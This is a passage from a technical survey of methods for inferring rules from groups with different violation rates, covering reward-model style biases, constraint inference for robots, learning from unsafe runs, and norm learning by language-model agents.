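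Model size is a less reliable label for some tasks than for others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with known correct answers. The labels matched the answers in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs for tasks the models carried out as agents, but in only about 66% for reasoning tasks. These figures cover fewer than a quarter of the pairs, because both responses were wrong in most of the others. Training a stronger student to prefer one 7B search model's responses to those of the 3B version even lowered the student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

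In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the main result. They took the questions from an existing dataset, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses with one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised a 1B model's average score on four tests from 38.75% to 43.55%. Training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. The original data also improved all six other models they tested, but responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of them worse.

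They attribute this to the two models' habits. If one model uses a feature in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, someone can pick the chosen response 70% of the time by looking only at that feature. This accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the two rates, the same formula as for the hostile subreddits. More data doesn't reduce it, because every pair comes from the same two models.

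An overall comparison can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of mathematical answers and 20% of coding answers, and the smaller one does the opposite. If there are as many mathematical questions as coding questions, both models use headings in half their answers, so headings don't help identify the source overall. Within either subject, though, guessing the source from whether an answer has headings is right 80% of the time, and a model can easily tell mathematics from code.

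With many sources, a model that supplies the chosen response for one question may supply the rejected one for another, so its habits tend to cancel out. Curci and colleagues found that adding sources helped most of their models even without a judge, though only partly. They also found that models trained on a single pair of sources separated chosen from rejected responses more accurately but did worse on the tests, as we would expect if they were telling responses apart by their sources' habits. But no number of sources would cancel out habits that all strong models share, such as writing longer answers.

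It is unclear why Geng and colleagues matched the results of the multi-model data with a single pair when Curci and colleagues couldn't. The studies used different pairs, questions and tests. Both included students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the student's size alone can't explain the difference.

### Do reward models recognise who wrote an answer?

Reward models score single answers, so they can carry a preference for one source into the training of many other models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 answers from a dataset built with 24 language models. They calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models. An answer that is much more probable under Gemma than under the other models, for example, is written in something like Gemma's style. The researchers then checked whether answers in a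 particular model's style received higher or lower rewards.

All five reward models showed the effect. The correlation between style and reward averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. Squaring these figures shows that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. Fein and colleagues reduced a bias towards long answers by removing one direction from the reward model's internal activity, but they consider style too entangled with content for such a simple correction.

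The correlation doesn't prove that the rewards are wrong. If Qwen's answers are better than Llama's, a perfect reward model would also favour answers that resemble Qwen's. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing answers of equal quality written in different styles.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this with 2,830 pairs of answers, both written by Gemini 3 Flash. For the chosen answer, the model received a list of what a particular user wanted covered, and for the rejected one it was told to avoid those things. As in RLCD, the instructions determine the label, so a reward model might detect the instructions' side effects instead of what the user wanted.

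To check, Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. So these reward models were not choosing between the answers by their exact wording. One of them, the 8B model Skywork-Reward-V2, had shown the style effect in Fein and colleagues' tests. The results are compatible, because favouring one language model's style doesn't help a reward model choose between two answers written by the same language model.

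The check is weaker evidence about training on such pairs, because the six reward models had learned from other data and could not have picked up the quirks of these pairs. Ma and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on the pairs, one using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", the other using measures such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers identified the chosen answers 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but an accuracy of 65% requires the groups to differ by 30 percentage points in some combination of these features, and the refund teams differ by only 20 points in what the company wants to learn.

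The chosen and rejected answers also differ in general quality. Human raters gave the chosen answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55, depending on the subject. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their meaning does not remove this difference.

### A model's own labels as the two groups

A language model can also create the two groups by sorting existing items. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) had a model label a collection of texts, for instance by marking answers to users' questions as safe or unsafe. Many labels were wrong, but the group marked "safe" normally contained a larger share of safe answers than the other group. The researchers treated both groups as unlabelled and trained a classifier on them by UU learning, with a correction for negative risk estimates. The classifier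 then relabelled the whole collection, which produced two purer groups, and they repeated the process five times. They estimated each class's share of each group from only 50 labelled examples.

They tested this on six collections, including the safety data, fake news, Romanian satire, patents and molecules. Accuracy on correctly labelled test items generally rose with each round, and with 50 labels it nearly matched the accuracy achieved using the exact shares. Asking GPT-4o to criticise and revise its own labels made them worse for the patents and molecules. The method has little difference to learn from when the two groups have nearly the same composition. It barely improved fake-news labels that started about 60% accurate, although it improved molecule labels that started at about 55%.

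The method's equations assume that wrongly labelled items are typical of their class, so that safe answers in the "unsafe" pile read like safe answers in the other. A model's mistakes are seldom typical. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 refund chats, of which 200 are violations, and marks a chat as a violation whenever it contains the "refund" marker, which appears in 60% of violations and 5% of compliant chats. The first pile then contains 120 violations and 40 compliant chats, and the second contains 80 violations and 760 compliant chats. The violation rates, 75% and 9.5%, are far apart. But every chat in the first pile contains the marker and no chat in the second does, so the distribution of chats within each class is completely different between the two piles.

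UU learning would reward the classifier for copying the mistake. The risk formula estimates an error rate of zero for a perfect detector and −19% for a detector that only looks for the marker, although the latter's true error rate is 12%. With the setting that Asano and colleagues used, the correction for negative estimates changes the −19% to about 0.02%, practically the same as the perfect detector's score. The marker is also much easier to learn. Each further round would produce the same two piles and would never find the 80 violations without the marker.

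Any model that labels chats from their text alone creates this problem to some degree, since a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to reproduce all its labels, right and wrong. Asano and colleagues' classifiers improved on the labels they started from, so the true classes were evidently easier to learn than the labelling model's errors. This is plausible when the errors are scattered, but less so when the model mislabels chats in a particular dialect or relies on a single word. With a few hundred correctly labelled chats, the company could detect such a pattern by checking which kinds of violation had been put in the wrong group. The 50 labels used to estimate the rates would be too few, since they would include only about ten violations, four of them without the marker.

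## Can agents infer prohibitions from safer and less safe behaviour?

When a robot crosses a room, each step determines where the next one starts, so avoiding a single forbidden spot can change the whole route. But a designer can easily obtain two groups with different violation rates by having people steer the robot safely a few times and training a second, less careful robot on the task alone. Software agents that join a community get no such demonstrations and have to learn from what the other members do and how they react.

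### What careful demonstrators avoid

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from a door to a desk as quickly as possible. The straight route crosses ten floor tiles, and a rug covers the middle four. The owner doesn't want the robot on the rug but never says so. She steers it around the rug in every demonstration.

A robot trained only to arrive quickly goes straight across. In reinforcement learning, its way of choosing actions is called a *policy*, and this policy earns the highest *reward*, which here is a score for speed. The learner assumes that the owner also wanted a high reward, so it infers that something on the faster route she passed up must be forbidden. The obvious candidates are the tiles that the robot crosses and the owner avoids. Researchers call this *constraint inference*.

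This is like the comparison of two teams, but it compares places instead of transcripts. The demonstrations have a violation rate of zero. The policy's rate is unknown, but it must be above zero if the policy earns more reward than any permitted route could.

The comparison marks too many tiles, though. Suppose the owner leaves the straight route after the first tile and rejoins it at the last. Her demonstrations then miss eight of the ten tiles, but only four of those are under the rug. The other four are bare floor, which she had no reason to visit once she decided to go around. A greeting such as "Hey there" had nothing to do with the refund rule, but here the rule itself changes what a careful demonstrator does where everything is allowed. Shared class-conditionals can therefore fail even when the demonstrator and the policy have the same goal.

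The learner also has to know the reward. If the owner avoids the window because the sun dazzles her, but the reward counts only time, the learner will conclude that the window side is forbidden.

### Two methods from 2024

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats constraint inference as positive-unlabelled learning. Every place in the demonstrations counts as allowed, and the places the policy visits are an unlabelled mixture of allowed and forbidden. The method relies on the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption, which here means the demonstrators and the policy spread their time the same way across all allowed places.

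Suppose the policy spends 40% of its time in forbidden places. Under SCAR, it visits each allowed place 60% as often as the demonstrators do. A classifier trained to distinguish the demonstrators' visits from the policy's, with equal weight on each set, then gives every allowed place a 1/1.6 = 62.5% chance of coming from the demonstrations and every forbidden place a 0% chance. A cut-off at half of 62.5%, or 31.25%, separates allowed places from forbidden ones.

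In their experiments, Peng and Billard set the cut-off by hand, at 0.2 or 0.3, instead of estimating that value. At 0.2, a place counts as forbidden if the policy spends at least four times as large a share of its time there as the demonstrators do. This tolerates moderate differences in habit, but it doesn't help with the bare floor beside the rug, where the demonstrators never go.

After each comparison, the policy trains again to avoid what the classifier has marked, then produces new runs. A run enters the next comparison only if it earns at least as much reward as the demonstration from the same starting point, since a run that earns less gives no reason to suspect a violation. In two of the three tasks, a run had to earn at least 5% more than the demonstration.

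Repeating the process causes a problem that Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. Once the policy stays out of a forbidden area, it collects no new data there, and the classifier may start to treat the area as allowed. Their method therefore stores the most suspicious places from each round and reuses them. But an allowed place stored by mistake will probably stay marked as forbidden, because neither the demonstrators nor the policy will go there and provide evidence that it is allowed.

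The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but two walls kept it in a narrower strip. In the second, it had to get around an irregular obstacle, and in the third, a more complex robot had to stay on one side of a wall. Agents that already knew the constraint supplied between 6 and 45 demonstrations per task. In the first two tasks, the method recovered the forbidden area more accurately than maximum-entropy constraint learning, a popular earlier method. In the third, where the boundary was a single straight line, the two methods were similarly accurate.

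The circle suits SCAR well, because the demonstrators and the policy behave alike between the walls. In a second paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) say that SCAR may be unrealistic and suit only specific environments. They replace it with a distance rule. A place the policy visits counts as reliably forbidden if its distance from the nearest places in the demonstrations exceeds a threshold. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate these places from the demonstrated ones.

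In the room with the rug, a threshold of one tile would clear the two bare tiles next to the start and end of the owner's route. But if she had kept close to the edge of the rug, the same threshold would also clear the outer part of the rug.

The threshold matters a lot, because at zero, nearly every place the demonstrators didn't visit would count as forbidden. For a simulated running robot, whose state consists of 18 positions, angles and speeds, a distance has no obvious meaning. Peng and Billard assumed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden, and chose the threshold to match. This is a guess at the policy's violation rate, so although the method doesn't assume SCAR, it still needs the same kind of outside information as other methods.

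In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching some tall cylinders. After training, the arm entered the forbidden space in only 0.47% of its steps. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was actually forbidden, so it ruled out about twice as much space as the true constraint. This may matter only if someone puts the target in a place that the learned constraint wrongly excludes.

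A robot's behaviour is a poor measure of what it has learned. Peng and Billard reran an earlier experiment that had judged one method better than another because its robot earned more reward. They found that both methods had inferred the constraint about equally well, and that the difference in reward came from how the experiment trained the robots afterwards.

The distance rule also learned a speed limit. The arm could move at up to 0.58 metres per second in each direction, but the demonstrators kept its vertical speed to 0.19. After learning from 30 demonstrations, the arm broke the demonstrators' limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for maximum-entropy constraint learning. Peng and Billard describe such a limit as the user's personal preference. A robot can reasonably adopt that preference in the user's home, but these demonstrations would look the same if the user moved slowly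 but had no objection to speed.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even if demonstrators tried everything that was safe, the learner would infer more prohibitions than the rule contains. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall and has no room to turn, it will crash. Careful drivers never get into that position, so a learner that marks whatever they avoid as forbidden will mark it too, although the car hasn't touched anything yet.

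In control engineering, a *backward reachable tube* contains the failure states and every state from which the agent can no longer avoid one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers this set rather than the failures alone.

The first of the proof's two steps compares a driver who must avoid the wall with one who must avoid the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube will hit the wall, so the first driver never enters the tube. The second driver never hits the wall, because the wall is part of the tube. The two rules therefore permit the same behaviour, and if both drivers want the same things, their demonstrations can't show which rule each one follows.

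The second step concerns a classifier trained to separate the states visited by an unconstrained policy from those visited by the demonstrators. The best such classifier scores each state by the logarithm of a ratio: how often the unconstrained policy visits the state, divided by how often the demonstrators do. The best group classifier uses the same ratio. The proof assumes that the unconstrained policy reaches every state at least occasionally, and that the demonstrators reach every state outside the tube. The ratio is then infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

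This argument doesn't require SCAR, because it depends only on whether demonstrators ever visit a state, not on how often. But it does require demonstrations that cover every safe state, and the owner who always walks around the rug doesn't provide them. Also, with a limited number of runs, a learner can't distinguish states that demonstrators never visit from states they rarely visit.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to get past a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and direction much more sharply than the other. They calculated each car's tube from its equations of motion, then ran constraint inference on about 200 demonstrations per car. Each learned constraint resembled the calculated tube, and the less agile car's was larger. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often used agile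 systems, which gave the impression that constraint inference recovers the true rule.

Learning the tube helps a robot that keeps the same body, since it doesn't have to work out for itself when to start braking, but moving the constraint to another robot can cause problems. An agile robot that learns from a clumsy one's demonstrations will keep an unnecessary distance from obstacles, and a clumsy robot that learns from a moderately agile one will add its own safety margin to the one already in the constraint. The constraint transfers without loss only if the first robot is so agile that its tube is no larger than the obstacle.

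The tube therefore reflects both the rule and the abilities of the agents that followed it. Collecting more demonstrations from the same kind of agent doesn't separate the two. Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics, then keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid.

### Learning from bad runs

Accidents and complaints often leave records of bad behaviour even when nobody has collected careful demonstrations. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 runs that all broke a safety limit and 200 unlabelled runs that broke it at a lower, unknown rate. From these, it learns a *cost*, a number between 0 and 1 that should be high when an action is risky in a given situation.

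The training draws one bag of runs from the bad group and one from the mixed group, then adjusts the cost so that the bad bag has the higher average total. Comparing runs one at a time would often be misleading or uninformative, because a single mixed run may be as bad as any in the bad group. If 10% of the mixed runs are safe, a bag of eight contains at least one of them 57% of the time, and a bag of 128, the size used in the main experiments, almost always does. As long as the bad runs all have about the same cost, one safe run is enough to bring the mixed bag's average below the bad bag's. The robot then learns by imitating the mixed runs, giving much more weight to those with a low cost.

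Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three, robots had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a robot had to circle an area, reach a goal or press buttons while staying out of hazardous places. The table shows each method's average cost compared with a reference policy that learned from the true rewards and costs, so a negative number means the method was safer than the reference. It also shows how much reward the safe and unsafe runs in the training data earned.

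| Task | SafeMIL's extra cost | Extra cost of the best other method | Average reward, safe runs | Average reward, unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 | 2,502 | 2,941 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 | 129 | 210 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 | 1,865 | 2,865 |
| Circle | 39.2 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Goal | 5.6 | 10.3 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Button | −10.3 | −15.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

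SafeMIL was the safest method in four tasks, but in the Circle task its extra cost was eight times that of the best alternative, a method that learns to prefer mixed runs to bad ones.

The unsafe runs earned more reward on average in every task, so a cost that increased with reward would also rank the two groups correctly. In the speed-limit tasks this would do little harm, since the robots earn reward by moving fast and break the rule by moving too fast. In the other tasks, such a cost could also penalise a robot for doing the task well.

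*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) later introduced a method for mixed groups that contain the whole range from safe to dangerous runs. It also learns a cost by requiring bad runs to score higher than mixed ones, and it trains the model to represent neighbouring moments in a run similarly. The robot then imitates the mixed runs, but training penalises actions that are predicted to lead to high costs later. Over the same six tasks, OSIL's policies were on average nearly 2.8 times safer than those of the best alternative tested. SafeMIL was not among the alternatives.

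They also ran OSIL with the true costs in place of the learned ones. The results were nearly identical in the speed-limit tasks. In the Goal and Button tasks, the learned costs led to safe behaviour but less reward than the true costs. This could be because the learned costs penalised some harmless behaviour that earns reward, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

OSIL still beat the alternatives in the Circle task when 20% of the runs labelled "bad" were actually random runs from the mixed group, but its results got worse as that share rose towards 50%. They also got worse when Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of bad runs from 50 to as few as 5.

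A difference in skill between the groups was more damaging. SafeMIL and OSIL both require bad runs that succeed at the task but are unsafe. When Burnwal and colleagues used bad runs that also earned little reward, none of the methods they tried learned to behave safely in either of two tasks. They explain that a robot can fail to earn reward in many ways, such as standing still, moving back and forth or heading away from the goal, and 50 runs are too few to cover them all. A company that compared its most careless support agents with everyone else would face the same difficulty if the careless agents were also bad at solving customers' problems.

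In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) deliberately group all unsafe runs with the safe runs that have the lowest reward, and label this group "undesirable". They can do this because they already know every run's reward and cost. They then train a policy to imitate the desirable runs and avoid the undesirable ones. This makes sense when the aim is a robot that is both safe and useful. But someone given only the two groups couldn't work out what is forbidden, because a run can be undesirable without breaking any rule.

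### A newcomer in a debate

A language-model agent that joins a community usually can't study a collection of demonstrations first. Wynn and colleagues found agents copying meaningless quirks in small debating groups. A newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B answered difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two established agents running on GPT-5 nano. The agents gave their answers, exchanged their reasoning and then revised their answers.

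The established agents followed a hidden norm and shared their reasoning only with agents that also followed it. If the newcomer broke the norm, it received the words "No response" instead. The newcomer answered more accurately when it could see the others' reasoning, so it benefited from learning the norm.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms, so that a model would have to learn them on the spot instead of remembering them from training. Some required a dagger symbol, some at least three paragraphs, and others an invented word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". Most required including something, so breaking one usually meant leaving it out.

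A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to learn the norm, even when it used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. One of the four versions they tried compares accepted messages with sanctioned ones to find the features that distinguish them, much as a group classifier would.

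The accepted messages came from the established agents and the sanctioned ones from the newcomer, which ran on a different model, so this comparison could also pick up differences in how the two models write. Comparing the newcomer's own accepted and sanctioned messages would avoid this, but a newcomer that has never followed the norm has no accepted messages to compare.

The comparing component learned some norms well and others not at all. With the model Qwen3 8B, it followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79% of the time, but never one requiring a star emoji. A simpler version did best on average, at 61%. It edited the newcomer's draft to look like the established agents' messages, without trying to state a rule.

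The kind of norm also made a large difference. Across all versions, newcomers followed norms that only required inserting something, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, compared with 17% for norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times. In some of the failures, newcomers had therefore probably discovered the norm but failed to carry it out.

### Copying quirks when copying is expensive

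To test whether newcomers could tell a norm from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave established agents individual quirks that the community didn't enforce. In one debate, the norm required a particular symbol, but the component concluded that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only quirks.

Newcomers that were better at following the norm also copied more quirks. Versions that paid attention to sanctions copied them somewhat less, but many combinations of model and component still reproduced the quirks more often than they followed the norm.

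These newcomers had better evidence than two support teams provide, because the quirks belonged to individual agents. If one established agent never uses a word and still takes part in the debate, the word can't be required. The newcomers could have ruled out many quirks this way, but mostly didn't.

Wynn and colleagues then made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its editing component were both told about the limit. An agent that had identified which behaviour the community enforced could have left out the quirks and still followed the norm.

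Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell in nearly every combination. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing component, lost more than half its performance on each. The losses were largest for the combinations that had copied the most quirks in the earlier test, which suggests that copying caused much of the drop. The word limit by itself could also make debating harder.

Children also copy needless actions. Wynn and colleagues cite developmental research that explains this as norm learning, in which a child who sees an adult do something with no obvious purpose infers that it is supposed to be done that way. In a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, which they also cite, preschoolers considered material costs and copied such actions selectively. The language-model agents were not selective in this way.

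This comparison is suggestive, but no children took part in the debates. A preschooler watching an adult handle an object has a much simpler task than an agent that must answer an exam question, find a hidden norm and stay within 200 words. The experiments with cartoon characters also showed that adults don't always separate habits from norms either.

### Learning from other people's sanctions

In NormGym, the simulated community where a red cross marks each violation, a newcomer can see every agent's sanctions, including its own. Li and colleagues placed the newcomer on a grid with one of ten layouts, such as a café or a clothing store, with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer had two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It could reach both without following the norm, but it lost reward for each violation.

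The 50 norms fall into four families. One forbids entering a zone or using a certain door, and another prescribes how an agent must move, for instance by waiting between steps. The remaining two concern other agents. One covers how to queue, and the other covers who may use which seats or doors. Norms about who may use them may depend on the colour of an agent's shirt, so the same step can be allowed for one agent and forbidden for another.

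The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm, and at least one other agent broke it during that time. The newcomer wrote down what it believed the norm to be and revised this as it went. Li and colleagues then stopped it from revising the belief and tested it in new situations, some in a layout it hadn't seen. They made the shortest route to the goals break the norm in every test, so an agent that ignored the norm could not succeed by luck.

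A red cross identifies the agent and the step, and the silence in the debating community at least applies to a single message. Both give a newcomer more information than a group's violation rate would. Agents still did poorly in these two experiments, which suggests that current agents would find it even harder to compare groups by reasoning about what they see, without training a classifier. Neither experiment tested this directly.

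The best of seven language models completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. The seven included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people to check that the tasks could be solved. Each person played under two norms from a set of 25, giving about four attempts per norm, and the human baseline is the best result for each norm. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time. The baseline therefore shows what people can achieve in NormGym, and a typical person would do worse. It also covers only half of the norms the models faced.

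The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from seeing others break or follow the rules. This is a serious limitation for an agent meant to learn prohibitions by observation, since it would have to break each rule to discover it. Additional training in predicting which actions were permitted, both for themselves and for other agents, helped somewhat but did little to improve how well the models learned from others' behaviour.

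## How can group habits be kept out of the learned rule?

Stopping the program from recognising the teams would keep their habits out of the learned rule, but it would also hide who breaks the rule. Researchers often do something similar when they adapt a classifier to new data. They train a network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and penalise it if a second network can tell from the numbers which dataset the item came from. If the numbers look the same for both refund teams, the program can't use them to tell who writes "Hey there" or who breaks the rule.

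### Erasing the teams erases the rule

Let z be the representation of a chat. If violations look the same in both teams, and so do compliant chats, then

p_A(z) − p_B(z) = (θ_A − θ_B) × (v(z) − c(z))

Successful training makes the left side zero for every z. The rate gap is 0.2, so v(z) − c(z) must be zero. Every value of z is then equally common in violating and compliant chats, and a detector that uses only z does no better than chance. *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis* (2019) reached the same conclusion for classifiers that predict whether a text is favourable.

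If the teams also differ in habits, z can still contain some information about violations, but not enough for a good detector. A detector that uses z must flag the same share of both teams' chats. If it flags 20%, it misses at least 10 violations per 100 chats in team A, which has 30, and wrongly flags at least 10 chats per 100 in team B, which has only 10 violations. Whatever share it flags, its error rates in the two teams add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between their violation rates. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a looser limit of this kind, about 2 points for the refund teams. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when classes are more common in one dataset than in the other.

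These papers assume that the learner has labels for one dataset. The refund company has none, so the difference between the teams is its only evidence about the rule. A penalty on everything that distinguishes the teams would also penalize the rule, because the learner can't tell the rule from a habit. The company has to name the habit, or find data in which the habit varies but the violation rate stays the same.

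The equation also shows that erasing is safe when two groups have the same violation rate, because the rule then creates no difference between them and any difference that remains is a habit. A company could penalise its program for distinguishing two teams with equal rates, then train it on two teams whose rates differ.

### Comparing like with like

If the company suspects that the greeting is affecting the learned rule, it can compare A's "Hey there" chats with B's, and A's other chats with B's other chats. Suppose again that the greeting opens 70% of A's chats and 30% of B's, and is unrelated to violations within each team. With 1,000 chats per team, the company can keep 300 with the greeting and 300 without it from each team. Both teams now use the greeting in half of their chats, but A still breaks the rule in 30% and B in 10%. The table shows the probability that the best group classifier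 gives to team A.

| Chat contains | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and "refund" marker | 83% | 67% |
| Greeting only | 67% | 47% |
| Marker only | 47% | 67% |
| Neither | 27% | 47% |

The greeting no longer affects the score. With the 59% cut-off, the program flags exactly the chats that contain the marker, so it still catches 60% of violations but flags 5% of compliant chats instead of 48%.

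Matching discarded 40% of the data here, and the share lost rises quickly with the number of habits. Ten independent habits, each found in 55% of A's chats and 45% of B's, can combine in 1,024 ways. Exact matching on all ten would keep fewer than half of each team's 1,000 chats. With 20 such habits, the company could expect to find about one matching pair. It would then have to match on a summary, such as the number of habits in each chat, or give more weight to chats that are unusual for their team.

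Matching also works for topic, dialect or task. For example, developers who put the same questions to two language models are matching on topic. The groups must still break the rule at different rates within each matched set. If agents on both teams skip the identity check for half of all refund requests, comparing only refund requests leaves no difference to learn from. The company also must not match on part of the violation itself, such as the word "refund", because that would remove the marker as thoroughly as matching removed the greeting.

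### One team before and after a warning

The best comparison for a team is often the same team at a different time. Suppose managers warn team A about premature refunds, and its violation rate falls from 30% to 10% in a follow-up audit. The same agents still serve the same kinds of customer, and 70% of their chats still open with "Hey there", so the greeting doesn't help a classifier learn to tell the old chats from the new ones. This works even if the company doesn't know the habit exists.

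Other things may have changed in the meantime. Suppose a spring sale makes every agent mention refunds more often, adding three percentage points to the marker's frequency in both teams. The frequency then falls from 21.5% to 13.5% in team A and rises from 10.5% to 13.5% in team B, which received no warning. Subtracting B's change from A's gives a fall of 11 points, which is what the rule alone would produce. Economists call this *difference in differences*. It assumes that, without the warning, the marker's frequency would have changed by the same amount in both teams, and that B's violation rate stayed the same.

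The warning must also change how often agents break the rule without changing how they do it. Suppose agents learn that supervisors search for "refund" and start writing "we'll send your money back" instead. If this phrase never appeared in compliant chats but went from 10% of violations before the warning to 60% afterwards, it would go from 3% to 6% of all A's chats, even though violations fell from 30% to 10%. The classifier would then treat a phrase found only in violations as a sign of improvement. Compliant chats may change too, for example if nervous agents become more formal with everyone.

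### Adding teams with different habits

Suppose the company has two more teams. Team C breaks the rule in 30% of chats, as A does, but greets customers the way B does. Team D breaks it in 10%, as B does, but greets customers the way A does. If the company pools A with C and B with D, the pools have violation rates of 30% and 10%, but "Hey there" appears in half of the chats in each pool.

With many teams, unrelated habits tend to cancel out even if nobody has noticed them. Suppose the use of a greeting typically varies by 20 percentage points from team to team. The typical difference between two pools is then about 14 points with four teams in each and about 6 with 25. The marker differs by 11 points between the pools in both cases. But a habit that is systematically more common in the worse teams doesn't cancel out, however many teams there are.

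Training on several groups helps keep group habits out of the learned rule only if those habits are unrelated to how often the groups break rules. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) presents a method for any number of groups, but it needs every group's rate of rule-breaking and assumes that violations have the same distribution in every group, as do permitted acts.

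Gamma-ray astronomers create such groups by moving their telescope. Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, wanted to separate gamma rays from the far more common particles that produce similar recordings. They compared recordings from the direction of the Crab Nebula, a known gamma-ray source, with recordings from empty patches of sky. The source and five empty patches lie on one ring in the camera's view, and every 20 minutes the telescope moves so that the source falls on a different part of the ring. A fault in one part of the camera therefore affects both groups.

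Classifiers trained on these two groups detected the nebula with a significance of about 26 standard deviations, as did a classifier trained on 240,000 labelled simulated events. When Pfahler and colleagues repeated the comparison with one of the empty patches in place of the source, the significance fell to about zero. The company could run a similar check on two teams with equal violation rates. If a detector flags many more chats from one team than from the other, it has probably learned a habit.

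The company could also rotate agents between managers, so that every agent's personal habits appear in both teams. If violation rates depend mainly on how strict a manager is, the teams would still break rules at different rates. Greetings that a manager insists on would still differ too. To make "Hey there" equally common in both teams, the company could tell a random half of each team to use it.

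### Rewriting the style

The company can also have a language model rewrite the chats it already has. The model could give every chat the same greeting, or put half of each team's chats in the other team's style while keeping the original team label. The wording would then reveal less about the team, but the rewrites would have to keep the refund offer and the identity check in their original order.

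*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewriting to reduce the biases of reward models. The paper studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been through the rewriter, whose own style would otherwise have distinguished them. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases.

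The training data partly explained this. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. To weaken such links, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with people, average of five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
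| Average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement about list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement about flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The increases in disagreement for lists and flattery show that adding a feature only to rejected answers can teach the model that the feature is bad when it may be irrelevant. Similarly, if a company added "Hey there" only to team B's chats, the model could learn to treat the greeting as a sign of compliance. Adding it to equal shares of both teams' chats would avoid this. The test pairs came from much the same rewriting process as the training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller for naturally written answers.

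This method works only for habits that somebody has named. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model name the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. They also matched pairs of existing answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score both answers in a pair equally. Neither answer helps with the new question, so any preference between them must come from something else, such as style.

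On a standard test, the best version chose the right answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method of removing such biases. It was more accurate than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Srivastava and colleagues also tried plain paraphrasing, but warn that a rewrite meant to change only the style may change the content.

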